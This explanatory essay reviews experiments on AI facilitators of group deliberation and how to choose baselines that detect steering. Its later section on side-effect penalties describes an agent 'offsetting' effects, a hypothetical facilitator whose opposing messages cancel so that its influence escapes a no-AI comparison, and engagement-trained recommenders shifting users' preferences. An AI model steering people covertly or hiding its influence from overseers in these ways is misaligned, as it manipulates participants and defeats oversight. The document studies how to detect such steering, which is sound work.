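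Averaging over framings can even point to the wrong majority if a framing pushes different people in different directions. Imagine 100 residents, of whom 60 prefer the park. Half of those 60 vote for the youth centre only under the first wording of a question, perhaps because it confuses them, and the other half do so only under the second. The 40 who prefer the youth centre always vote for it. The youth centre then gets 70 votes under each wording, and so 70 on average, although most residents want the park. Goldin and Reck prove that this kind of reversal is possible whenever researchers can't assume that a framing pushes everyone the same way.

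The average can still serve as a baseline for steering, because we are only asking whether the AI's choice of framing moved the result compared with a random draw. But an AI can move a result away from the average and closer to what people want. In the referendum example, if the AI's groups voted 71% in favour, the result would be 6 points above the average but would exactly match the vote among people with stable opinions.

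### Drawing arguments at random

No published experiment with an AI facilitator appears to include this full comparison. Parisi and colleagues randomised the facilitator's style, and Li and colleagues randomised whether people talked to an AI beforehand, but neither team drew the framing from a list.

The nearest thing to a random draw of framings is ArgumentBot, from *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, which draws arguments instead. In two experiments in 2024, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants in the UK, groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with a list of arguments, picked a missing one at random and posted a message asking whether the group had considered it.

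Groups without the bot raised an average of 14.7 different arguments in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second. When the bot appeared as a moderator, the averages were 16.2 and 17.4. These counts leave out the bot's own messages, so the participants themselves raised more arguments, though some of them may only have repeated what the bot had suggested.

The list came from the researchers' survey of 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society across Europe, not from the AI. Two of the researchers sorted the answers into 38 arguments. By a rough count, 17 favour AI in healthcare and 21 oppose it, so a random draw from the full list would produce an opposing argument 55% of the time. Some arguments are near-copies, such as "diagnosis speed" and "timeliness of diagnosis". Merging these and other close matches leaves about 15 arguments in favour and 18 against, which is still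 55% against. Near-copies matter less here than in the council's example because both sides have some.

The prompt tells the language model to choose an argument "randomly", but language models tend to favour some answers when asked to do that. An ordinary random number generator would be more reliable. The draw also lacks fixed weights, because the bot chooses only from arguments that nobody has raised. If a group has already raised eight arguments in favour and four against, 17 of the remaining 26 are against, and the chance of an opposing argument rises to 65%. The bot therefore tends to argue against whichever side has made more of its case, though that may be good facilitation.

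The experiments also compared the bot with no bot, and they measured the arguments people raised rather than what the groups decided. A modest change would let this design test an AI facilitator's own selections. In half of the groups, the AI would choose which missing arguments to introduce, and in the other half, a random number generator would choose from the same missing arguments. All the groups would then vote on whether healthcare should use AI, and the difference between the two sets of votes would show how much the AI's choice of arguments had influenced the votes.

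## One AI facilitator judged against several baselines

Most of the experiments described so far compare an AI with one baseline, so it's hard to tell how a different baseline would have changed the conclusion. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* uses three baselines in one experiment. Alsobay and colleagues randomly assigned 281 groups of five people to one of four arms: no facilitator, a one-time message, a human facilitator, or an AI facilitator running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

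### The hidden-profile task

Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host an event like the Olympics. This was a hidden-profile task, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that some of them hold privately. There were ten facts about each city, and each member saw only 14 or 15 of the 30. If a favourable fact counts as +1, an unfavourable one as −1 and a neutral one as 0, the cities score as follows.

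| City | Score on all the facts | Score on one member's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Eldoron | 6 | 1 or 2 |
| Myloria | 2 | 3 |
| Cragnio | 0 | 1 or 2 |

Eldoron was clearly the best choice, but the facts each member had favored Myloria. A group that voted on first impressions would probably have chosen Myloria unanimously.

The one-time message told members that people might have different information and asked them to encourage everyone to share it. It scrolled out of view as the chat went on. In the third arm, a sixth participant acted as the human facilitator. The core instructions for both this person and the AI were to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of the pros and cons. Neither had any information about the cities. The AI posted every 90 seconds and whenever a member tagged it.

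### What the AI changed

The main outcome was how many different facts came up in the discussion. The table shows the AI's effect on that and two other outcomes.

| Baseline | Facts shared | Groups in which every member added a new fact | Groups that chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | +2.9 | +22 points | −8 points |
| One-time message | +1.58 | +17 points | +2 points |
| Human facilitator | +2.47 | +14 points | −7 points |

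The AI significantly increased the number of facts shared relative to all three baselines, in the statistical sense. The results also fit the identity from the opening section, that two effects differ by exactly the difference between their baselines. The AI's effect was 2.9 relative to no facilitator and 1.58 relative to the message. The difference is 1.32, which matches the effect Alsobay and colleagues report for the message relative to no facilitator. The AI's effect relative to the human facilitator was 2.47, and subtracting that from 2.9 gives 0.43, the human facilitator's effect relative to no facilitator.

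A single sentence at the start may have achieved nearly half of what the AI did. That estimate is rough because the message's effect was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to +3.0 facts, calculated from the reported t-statistic. Still, an organiser who could easily post such a message should judge the AI by the 1.58 rather than the 2.9.

The human facilitators hardly changed how many facts came up, so the AI's effect relative to them is close to its effect relative to no facilitator. They also worked differently from the AI, sending on average nine messages of nine words each, while the AI sent seven messages of 79 words. The AI addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, for instance to say that the group hadn't heard from Red yet. Human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs, and almost a quarter of the human facilitators never did.

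Alsobay and colleagues suggest that calling on people directly may explain the extra facts. Every member added at least one new fact in 61% of groups with the AI facilitator, compared with 47% with a human facilitator, 44% with the message and 39% with no facilitator or message. The most active member of a group didn't contribute more with the AI than without it, so the gain seems to come from people who would otherwise have added nothing.

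### Which city the groups chose

Eldoron won in 31% of groups without a facilitator, 21% of groups with the message, 30% with a human facilitator and 23% with the AI. A researcher who had compared the AI only with no facilitator might have reported that it made decisions worse, by 8 points. Compared only with the message, the AI would have seemed to make decisions slightly better.

Neither report would have been justified, because the four rates are not statistically distinguishable (p = 0.42). The percentages imply that 22 of 70 groups chose Eldoron without a facilitator and 16 of 70 did with the AI, so the 8-point difference is only six groups. Each of the three effects has a margin of error of roughly 15 points.

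The result also doesn't show that the AI had no effect on decisions. Alsobay and colleagues chose the number of groups to detect a difference of two facts, which takes far fewer groups than detecting a small difference in decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 31% to 23%, they would have needed about 480 groups in each arm instead of 70.

More facts didn't lead to better choices. If every group had simply added up the facts raised in its discussion, 63% of the AI's groups would have chosen Eldoron, but only 23% did. The other arms had a similar gap (60% against 31% without a facilitator, for example). Across all the groups, the choice depended more on facts about Myloria than on facts about Eldoron. Alsobay and colleagues think this may be because everyone started out preferring Myloria and gave more weight to what they already believed.

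The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the AI influenced the discussion, but not that it steered the decision. If the study had measured only facts shared, readers could easily have thought the AI did both.

### What the human arm can show

The human facilitator was an ordinary participant from Prolific with no training. The comparison is fair in one sense, since the person and the AI had the same instructions. But the study didn't compare the AI with a professional facilitator, so the 2.47 figure is of little use to a group that could afford one. Alsobay and colleagues looked up 316 American facilitators in a directory in February 2025, and the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day.

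Participants also knew whether their facilitator was a person or an AI, so the comparison includes any effect of that knowledge. Because each human facilitator ran only one group, the experiment can't separate differences between human facilitators from ordinary differences between groups.

Exclusions are another concern. The researchers kept a group only if every participant sent at least one message and finished the study, and the group sent at least ten messages in total. They dropped 15 groups from the human arm and seven from each of the others. The difference could be chance (p = 0.21), and Alsobay and colleagues point out that a group of six has one more person who can drop out. But the extra person explains only part of the difference. If groups of five fail 9% of the time and each person is equally likely to cause the failure, groups of six should fail about 11% of the time, whereas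 the human arm lost 18% of its groups.

The rule would also have removed any group whose human facilitator never posted. If there were such groups, the human arm kept only the facilitators who posted, which would make human facilitation look better than it was. The lost groups could also change the sign of the AI's effect on decisions, even before accounting for chance. If all 15 groups lost from the human arm would have chosen Eldoron and none of the seven lost from the AI arm would have, the AI's effect would be −22 points instead of −7. In the opposite case, it would be +5. Neither extreme is likely.

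### A similar experiment with a different result

Córdova and colleagues also used a hidden-profile task, and their AI facilitator did improve decisions. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the best of three job candidates. With the AI, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), whether it posted to the whole group or messaged each member privately. The gain of 24 percentage points was statistically significant.

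In both experiments, the baseline groups had no facilitator and did about equally well (31% and 32.6%), so the baseline can't explain why one AI's effect was +24 points and the other's −8. The tasks are a more likely reason. In the hiring task, each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so members disagreed from the start and had a reason to compare what they knew. In the city task, they all agreed on the wrong answer. Córdova and colleagues also used a newer model, GPT-5, which posted only when it judged that a message would help.

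The two studies also counted successes differently. A group in the hiring task was right only if all three members voted for the best candidate, whereas a majority was enough in the city task. In the hiring task, the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high in groups with the AI as in groups without it. Some of the 24 points may therefore come from the AI getting the last member to go along with a choice the other two would have made anyway. Recounting the same votes by majority would show how many. This is less of a problem in the city task, because about 90% of its groups were unanimous.

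A reminder to share information might also explain part of the gain, as it may have in the city task. The hiring experiment had neither a message arm nor a human facilitator, and Córdova and colleagues say the comparison with trained facilitators remains open.

### The Habermas Machine and human mediators

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) compared the Habermas Machine, an earlier AI mediator from Google DeepMind, with several baselines. They tested it with people in the UK on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They collected the data in 2023 with versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so the results are a poor guide to what current mediators can do, but the comparisons are still instructive.

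Groups usually have five members, who each write a short opinion in private. One language model drafts 16 possible statements from these opinions, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election to select a winning draft, and repeats this process to produce several statements for the group. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of their favourite. The system then drafts revised statements, and the members rank those too.

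To compare the AI with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to be the mediator. These mediators had instructions on how to write a good statement and could earn a bonus if the group preferred theirs. The other five members read one statement by the human and one by the AI without knowing how the rest of the group would judge them. They preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

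The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters also judged them clearer. On the three measures closest to neutrality, the raters judged the AI's statements less likely to express the writer's own opinion, and found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

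The human mediators weren't professionals, and this experiment compared only first drafts, with no critique phase. In the other experiments, members preferred the AI's revised statement to its first one about two thirds of the time. A human mediator might also have improved their statement after seeing the same criticisms, so we can't infer from the 56% how the full procedure would compare with a human mediator who could revise.

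The comparison also measures which text people liked, but a mediator could write the more popular statement without changing anyone's opinion, or change some opinions with the less popular one.

### Whether the AI or the mediation produced agreement

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other. A group that splits four to one scores 60 (80 − 20). In three sets of groups that used the Habermas Machine, agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points, or about 8 on average.

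The researchers recruited another 75 groups to test whether people would have moved closer together just from learning what the others thought. Members of these groups read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. Their agreement fell by half a point, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the mediated and unmediated procedures was significant (p = 0.006).

These people were recruited in a separate round, though, so random assignment doesn't guarantee that they were like the others. They also couldn't reply to each other, so the comparison shows that the mediated procedure produced more agreement than reading a set of opinions did, but not what an ordinary conversation would have produced. In the charity experiment, groups that chatted without a facilitator came to agree a great deal more, although Parisi and colleagues measured agreement on a different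 scale.

The comparison also doesn't show that the mediator had to be an AI. Tessler and colleagues found that opinions converged by a similar amount in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the AI's. They suggest that the convergence may come from mediation itself rather than anything distinctive about the AI. If so, most of the 8 points would disappear with human mediators as the baseline.

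This analysis was exploratory, and it can't separate the AI's effect from the human mediator's because members read both statements in every round. The AI's statement could have contributed to the convergence even in rounds that the human won. Those rounds are also not a random sample, since they may have involved easier questions or unusually good mediators. A cleaner test would randomly assign some groups to a human mediator and others to the AI, and show each group only its own mediator's statements.

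The study also measures fairness, using the proportion of a group that holds each view as the baseline. The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. In an analysis of the text, its opinions had a weight of 29% in the AI's first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so the revised statements gave the minority more than its proportional weight. Yet members' own opinions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Groups without a mediator can also drift towards the majority, so this shift isn't evidence of the AI's influence. But it does show that members can move towards the majority even when the statements they read favour the minority.

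### The virtual citizens' assembly

Only one of the experiments asked every group the same questions, which is necessary for seeing whether opinions moved in a common direction. Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people representative of the UK population, who used the Habermas Machine to consider nine questions over three weekly sessions.

Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Evidence was weaker for shifts towards encouraging national pride (42% to 57%), raising the minimum wage (77% to 85%) and reaching net zero emissions (75% to 80%). Opinions on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in people's ratings was not significant.

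The assembly had no comparison group without AI, so these are only before-and-after changes. The AI's effect on support for easier entry could be 12 points, zero, or negative if people would have moved further without it.

The direction of the shifts doesn't settle the matter. Four of the five are towards positions usually associated with the left, as a left-leaning AI might produce, but the fifth is towards more support for national pride. All five are also towards agreeing with the statement people rated. That would fit an AI that tends to write in favour of whatever the question proposes or, equally well, people who had become more willing to agree.

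### Why the bias test can't rule out a common shift

Tessler and colleagues tested whether the AI tended to favour agreement. They used a program that converts text into numbers to place each opinion and each AI statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". For each group and question, they calculated the proportion of AI statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. They checked whether groups with a higher proportion of these statements had more members who moved towards agreement. The relationship was not significant (p = 0.152).

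The summary at the front of the article states that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". That is stronger than the test allows, because every group in it used the same AI. Write $C_g$ for the change in support in group $g$, and $x_g$ for the proportion of its statements on the "agree" side. A simple model of the change is

$$C_g = d + s + \beta x_g + e_g$$

Here $d$ is the change that deliberation would have produced without AI, $s$ is a shift that the AI causes in every group, $\beta$ is the extra change associated with more statements on the "agree" side, and $e_g$ is chance variation. The test estimates $\beta$ by comparing groups. It can't estimate $s$, which is the same in every group and so cancels out. The average change can't separate $s$ from $d$ either, because it includes their sum.

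Suppose three groups had 40%, 50% and 60% of their statements on the "agree" side, and support for easier asylum entry rose by 12 points in all three. Then $\beta$ is zero, and the test finds no bias. That is correct if groups without AI would also have moved by 12 points. But if they wouldn't have moved at all, the AI shifted every group by 12 points and the test can't detect it, because the data from the three groups are the same in both cases.

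This kind of shift could come from anything the statements all share that the "agree" score misses, such as which arguments come first or how warmly the text describes one side. The comparison could also miss a lean that the score does pick up if that lean were about equally strong in every group, because there would be little variation to compare.

Common shifts occur in practice. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found a pro-life bias in contextual claims generated by xAI's model Grok, and traced it largely to one of the guidelines in the model's design. Without that guideline, the bias was no longer statistically significant. All users of a system with that guideline would have received text with the same bias, so comparing them with each other wouldn't have revealed it.

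Even as a test of $\beta$, the result is imprecise. The estimate was 0.11 (standard error 0.07). Read as proportions, this means that if all of a group's statements leaned towards agreement, about 11 percentage points more of its members would move towards agreement than if none did. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +25 points, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or quite a strong one. Errors in the "agree" score would also pull the estimate towards zero. When the researchers applied the score to participants' written opinions, it explained 41% of the variation in how strongly those participants said they agreed.

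In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, several of the same researchers again describe the test as showing no statistical relationship, but they also call their text-scoring method imperfect and want better measures for monitoring AI mediators. Better scores would give a more precise $\beta$, but finding $s$ requires groups from the same population that consider the same nine questions without the AI. Li and colleagues had such groups, so they could compare the overall change in opinion with and without their AI.

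### What each comparison allows us to conclude

The table covers the main comparisons in the three studies. The last column gives the most that each finding supports.

| Comparison | Finding | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Alsobay and colleagues: AI and no facilitator | 2.9 more facts shared | The AI gets groups to share more information than they would alone |
| Alsobay and colleagues: AI and a one-time message | 1.58 more facts shared | The AI adds something that a single reminder doesn't |
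| Alsobay and colleagues: AI and an untrained human facilitator | 2.47 more facts shared | The AI draws out more facts than an untrained person with the same instructions; a professional might do better |
| Alsobay and colleagues: choice of city in all four arms | AI's effect −8, +2 or −7 points, with no significant difference between arms | None about the direction of any effect on decisions |
| Córdova and colleagues: AI and no facilitator | 24 points more groups unanimously right | An AI can improve unanimous decisions in a task where members start out disagreeing |
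| Tessler and colleagues: AI's and human mediators' statements | AI's preferred 56% to 44% | People somewhat prefer the AI's first drafts to those of nonprofessionals |
| Tessler and colleagues: AI mediation and reading others' opinions | Agreement up about 8 points with the AI, unchanged without | Mediation produces more agreement than reading does; a human mediator might produce as much |
| Tessler and colleagues: assembly before and after AI mediation | Support for easier asylum entry up from 39% to 51% | Opinions moved during the process, for reasons that may or may not include the AI |
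| Tessler and colleagues: AI-mediated groups with each other | No significant link between the statements' lean and changes of opinion | No detectable effect of differences in lean between groups; a shift common to all of them remains possible |

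## Deciding whether a measured difference is objectionable

In the main example, groups with the AI gave the youth centre 45% and groups without it gave 40%. If this difference held across enough groups to rule out chance, the council would know that the AI had influenced the decision, but not whether the residents had a reason to complain.

The AI might have invited a quiet resident to speak, and she then mentioned that the nearest other youth centre has closed. Or it might have repeated one person's proposal until the others gave in. Either could produce the same 5-point difference, and comparison with a baseline measures only its size and direction.

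### Questions with and without a right answer

When a question has a right answer, a measured difference is usually objectionable only if it moves groups away from that answer. In the hiring task, the researchers knew which candidate was best, and the AI helped by raising the share of groups that unanimously chose that candidate by 24 percentage points. The method still matters a little, because an AI that gets people to choose the right candidate by flattering them could probably get them to choose the wrong one next time.

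Facts alone can't determine whether 45% is the right share for a youth centre. How many teenagers would use it is a factual question, but how much their evenings matter compared with a better playground is a question of values, and people who understand all the facts can still disagree about it. The council could test residents on the facts after the discussion. If those who learned the most also changed their minds the most, learning may explain some of the 5 points. But the council has no correct answers against which to judge the part of the shift that concerns values.

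### Four tests on one case

The council can instead vary the conditions and see how the shift changes. Suppose the area leans towards the park, so that the youth centre's supporters are the minority in 70% of groups and the park's supporters in the other 30%. The AI normally names the youth centre first. The results below are invented.

| Test | What the council does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different presentation | Runs more groups in which the AI gives the same facts but names the park first | The youth centre gets 44% instead of 45% |
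| Informed endorsement | Tells residents about the 5-point difference and lets each of them revise the split privately | The average falls from 45% to 44% |
| Swapped positions | Compares groups in which each side is the minority | Relative to groups without AI, the AI moves the split 8 points towards the youth centre when its supporters are the minority, but only 2 points towards the park when the park's are |
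| Several baselines | Compares the AI with no facilitator, the printed card and council officers | +5, +2 and −2 points |

**Different presentation.** A good reason should still persuade people when someone words it differently. Naming the park first removes only one of the 5 points, so the order explains little of the shift. But this test can't detect a slanted choice of facts. If the AI always mentions the closed youth centre and never the park's broken lights, rewording won't remove the shift. The test can also make clear presentation look objectionable. Residents may understand costs better in a table than in a paragraph, so an effect that disappears when a paragraph replaces the table isn't necessarily bad.

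**Informed endorsement.** The residents hardly revise the split once they know about the AI's effect. This offers some reassurance, but they are judging the split with opinions that the AI helped to form, and they may not want to go back on something they agreed with their neighbours. The council should give the same information to the groups without AI. If those groups stay near 40%, each set of residents endorses its own result, and the test can't show which result is better.

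Existing surveys don't quite apply this test. After each round with the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues asked participants what best expressed their current view. Participants chose the final group statement in 66.6% of rounds and their own original opinion in 33.3%. But nobody had told them about any effect of the AI on opinions, so they were endorsing a statement rather than the AI's influence on them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* adds that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, but they couldn't have reported pressure they hadn't noticed. In the charity experiment, participants preferred the facilitators that had shifted their allocations.

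**Swapped positions.** Here the AI does badly, because it helps one minority four times as much as the other. Its overall effect is

$$0.7 \times 8 - 0.3 \times 2 = 5 \text{ points}$$

If the facilitator had helped both minorities by 8 points, it would still have raised the youth centre's share by $0.7 \times 8 - 0.3 \times 8 = 3.2$ points, because the youth centre's supporters are the minority more often. Only the other 1.8 of the 5 points would then come from unequal help. But equal treatment doesn't determine how much help a minority should get. If the right amount was 2 points for both sides, equal help would account for only 0.8 of the 5 points, and the excess would be 4.2.

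This test's weakness is that the two sides may not have equally good cases. A facilitator shouldn't work as hard for a false claim about the costs as for a true one. Even on values, the park's supporters may have had fewer points that were new to the others, in which case the same invitation to speak would have had less effect. The test may also leave out a third group, such as residents who want to save the money.

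A shift that appears against several baselines is less likely to result from a peculiarity of one of them. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, a reply in *Science* about AI that agrees too readily with its users, makes the related point that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, a neutral outside opinion, an editor and an assistant, and expect a different amount of agreement from each.

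Here the differences have conflicting signs, because the AI's 45% falls within the baselines' range of 40% to 47%. But adding a baseline can only widen that range, which makes the test easier to pass. If the AI's average were 50%, its developer could bring it within the range by adding a comparison with facilitators who openly favour the youth centre and get 55%. The baselines may also share a bias, in which case a fair AI could fall outside the range.

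Of the four results, the council most needs to explain the gap between 8 and 2 points. The council should read the chats in which the park's supporters were the minority and count how often the AI invited them to speak. If it invited them as often as the other minority, the residents have little to complain about. If it invited them less often, the council should fix that, even though groups with the AI came closer to the officers' result than groups without it.

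### Belief in the AI's objectivity

People may accept an AI's summary because they think a machine is impartial. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this possibility in May 2025 in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter to *Science* about the Habermas Machine. According to the summary in MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements or how its developers tuned the model. They call for research on how these perceptions affect outcomes.

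The rule a mediator uses to choose between draft statements can change the result. Suppose it has two drafts and predicts how much each of the five residents would agree with them, from 0 to 10. The first draft scores 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and the second scores 6 from everyone. The first wins under a rule that picks the highest average (7.4 against 6), but the second wins under a rule that protects the least satisfied member (6 against 1). The developers of the Habermas Machine considered both kinds of rule for an earlier version before they settled on a ranked-choice method. A resident who believes the AI simply reports what the group thinks doesn't realise that somebody had to choose a rule.

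Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had generated the statements, so any extra trust this produced is part of the mediation's measured effect. Henrik Skaug Sætra similarly worries in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that people who think AI statements are neutral may examine them less critically.

Most of the evidence on labels suggests the opposite. Earlier experiments had given mixed results, but in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of UK adults found an article less accurate when it had an AI label. The Germans whom Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed expected deliberation to be worse with AI. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, the label did not significantly change how many arguments people raised.

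None of this rules out Cohen and Kugelberg's explanation, because people who distrust AI on average may still defer to a system that seems to be adding up their own opinions. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* found that messages were not significantly more or less persuasive with an expert AI label than with a human expert label or no label, which suggests that naming an AI as the source added little authority. But unlike a mediator's statement, those messages weren't presented as the views of the reader's own group, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

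A direct test would give every group the same AI and vary only what the groups are told about it. Some groups would learn only that an AI wrote the statement. The others would also learn that its developers chose how to weigh members' opinions, and that weighing them another way could have produced a different statement. If the second set of groups converged less than the first, some of the first set's convergence probably came from mistaken trust.

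The Habermas Machine's developers don't appear to have published a direct reply to the letter. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, which several of them wrote later, doesn't cite it and deals mainly with the opposite problem, that people may distrust an algorithm even when it works well. It proposes explaining how the system works and letting participants see and correct the AI's predictions of what they would prefer. Those remedies would also help with the misplaced trust that concerns Cohen and Kugelberg, but in that case they would succeed if people understood the system better, even if they trusted it less.

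### Agreement as a goal

All four tests check whether the AI favours one option. A facilitator could pass them all and still push every group towards a compromise. In the charity experiment, for example, the AI was prompted to help groups reach consensus.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation*, argues that a system built to produce agreement already contains a view of what good deliberation is. On this account, the Habermas Machine treats agreement as necessary, so a discussion that ends with irreconcilable positions counts as a failure. Participants also never defend their views to each other. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom the system is named, required only that people be open to agreement. He called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article that Palomo Hernández quotes, and he thought decisions should remain open to challenge.

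Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this. They write that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". According to the later article, such a statement could say that the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y. The process also doesn't require everyone to end up on the same side. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6% after the mediation, so most groups still disagreed.

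This seems a good answer about the statements, but a weaker one about how the study measures success. One of the study's main questions is whether groups end up less divided. By that measure, five residents who all move to 45% do better than five who understand each other perfectly and still disagree. Sætra also points out that the study didn't measure whether participants came to respect or understand each other more.

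The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* objects more broadly that deliberative approaches tend to overlook the organised factions that compete for power in politics. If a youth charity and a park society are fighting over the council's budget, agreement among five residents in a chat won't end the fight, and may hide it from the council.

In an experiment, researchers therefore shouldn't count a rise in agreement as a benefit by default. They can let groups report that they couldn't agree, and count how often groups do so with and without the AI.

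### Side effects and natural shifts

Researchers in AI safety faced a similar problem when they tried to stop AI agents from disrupting their surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a reward for its task and subtract a penalty for changing the world:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $d$ is the distance between the resulting state $s_{t+1}$ and a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is meant to make an agent walk around a vase instead of breaking it, while still letting it break eggs when its task is to make an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

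The first baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. An agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. For a group, the starting state is its members' initial opinions, and a facilitator trained to preserve those would have an incentive to change the subject whenever one resident was about to persuade another. Kroner Dale and colleagues make the same objection to rewarding AI models for leaving users' views unchanged, because the models might prevent people from changing their minds even when they want to.

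The second baseline is inaction, or what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, which corresponds to a group without AI. It avoids the sushi problem but creates an incentive for "offsetting". In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back so that it breaks as it would have anyway. A facilitator could similarly ask a question that brings out a fact that would raise the youth centre's share from 40% to 47%, then leave the fact out of its summary, which brings the share back to 40%. A comparison with groups without AI would show no effect, although the AI had shifted the group's allocation twice.

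The third is stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything that has already happened. For a facilitator, let $V_k$ be the average final share if the AI posts its first $k$ messages and then stays silent. The effect of message $k$ is $V_k - V_{k-1}$. If the AI posts $K$ messages in total, these effects add up to its overall effect relative to no AI:

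$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (V_k - V_{k-1}) = V_K - V_0 = D_{\text{no AI}}$$

In the example, the question has an effect of +7 points and the summary has an effect of −7. These sum to zero, so the total alone would not show that either had an effect. Researchers could estimate each effect separately by silencing the AI at randomly chosen moments, though this would require many groups.

A stepwise penalty would also apply to the helpful question. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task's reward to distinguish breaking the eggs from breaking the vase, but when people divide money between two good causes, no such reward determines whether a 7-point change is more like breaking the eggs or the vase.

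In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) apply the idea of a baseline to people's preferences. A recommender system chooses what users see online, and one trained to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to make their preferences easier to satisfy. The researchers define "safe shifts" as preference changes they somewhat trust, and measure how far a recommender departs from them. They consider users' initial preferences as a baseline but call that "very crude", since people change naturally. Their main candidate is the natural preference shift, which they approximate by how preferences would change if the recommender chose content at random.

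In simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards one point. When users were shown random content instead, their preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. Because the users were simulated, this shows that the method can work but not how real people change.

The nearest equivalent for a facilitator is to choose the framing at random. If the order of the projects were random, the residents' groups would average 44.5%, halfway between 45% and 44%. The four approaches would then classify the same AI very differently.

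| Baseline | Youth centre's share | What would count as steering |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 35% before the discussion | All 10 points, including what residents persuaded each other of |
| Inaction | 40% without AI | The net 5 points, but not messages whose effects cancel out |
| Stepwise inaction | The share if the AI had stopped before each message | Every message that changes the final split, even if a later one reverses it |
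| Natural shift | 44.5% with a random order | Half a point, from always naming the youth centre first |

The last figure is small partly because the analogy with recommenders is imperfect. Carroll and colleagues treat random content as an approximation to having no recommender. A facilitator that names the projects in random order still asks its questions and writes its summaries, so the baseline still includes most of its influence.

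But their way of measuring distance is useful for the endorsement test. It compares how much users value their choice under their new preferences with how much they would have valued it under the safe ones. Suppose residents whose discussion the AI facilitated rate the 45% split 8 out of 10, and residents who talked without it rate the same split 6. The endorsement test would record only the 8, but if the council regards unaided discussion as safe, this measure also gives a distance of 2 points.

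Carroll and colleagues treat a large distance as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of manipulation. They accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders because no list of safe shifts is complete. Researchers have been similarly cautious in more recent work on conversational AI. Hewitt and colleagues in effect use deliberative polls as the safe shift, and also recommend investigating large departures from it. Li and colleagues observed no biasing effect in their experiment, but warn that even a carefully designed "neutral" AI could steer opinion unintentionally. They call for further audits and for developers to publish their prompts.

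## Choosing baselines and reporting the result

Researchers who argue about a baseline are often arguing about what the study is for. An expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health noticed this in trials of behavioural treatments such as psychotherapy. *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019) gives the panel's advice to settle the purpose first, choose the baseline that best serves it, and only then deal with cost, ethics and other obstacles.

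### The steps in order

For a council that is thinking about using an AI facilitator, the steps would be:

1. State the decision that the study will inform. The council wants to know whether to let an AI run its budget meetings.
2. Name what would happen if the council didn't use the AI. An officer would run the meetings.
3. Make that the primary baseline.
4. Add a second baseline with a different assumption about neutrality. Officers are a standard of impartial conduct, so the council might add groups without a facilitator, which are a standard of non-interference.
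5. Give every arm the same time, information and steps, except where a difference is part of what the council is choosing between.
6. Fix the outcome and its direction in advance. Here the outcome is the youth centre's share after the discussion, and a positive effect means more money for the youth centre.
7. Report every comparison, including any that showed nothing.

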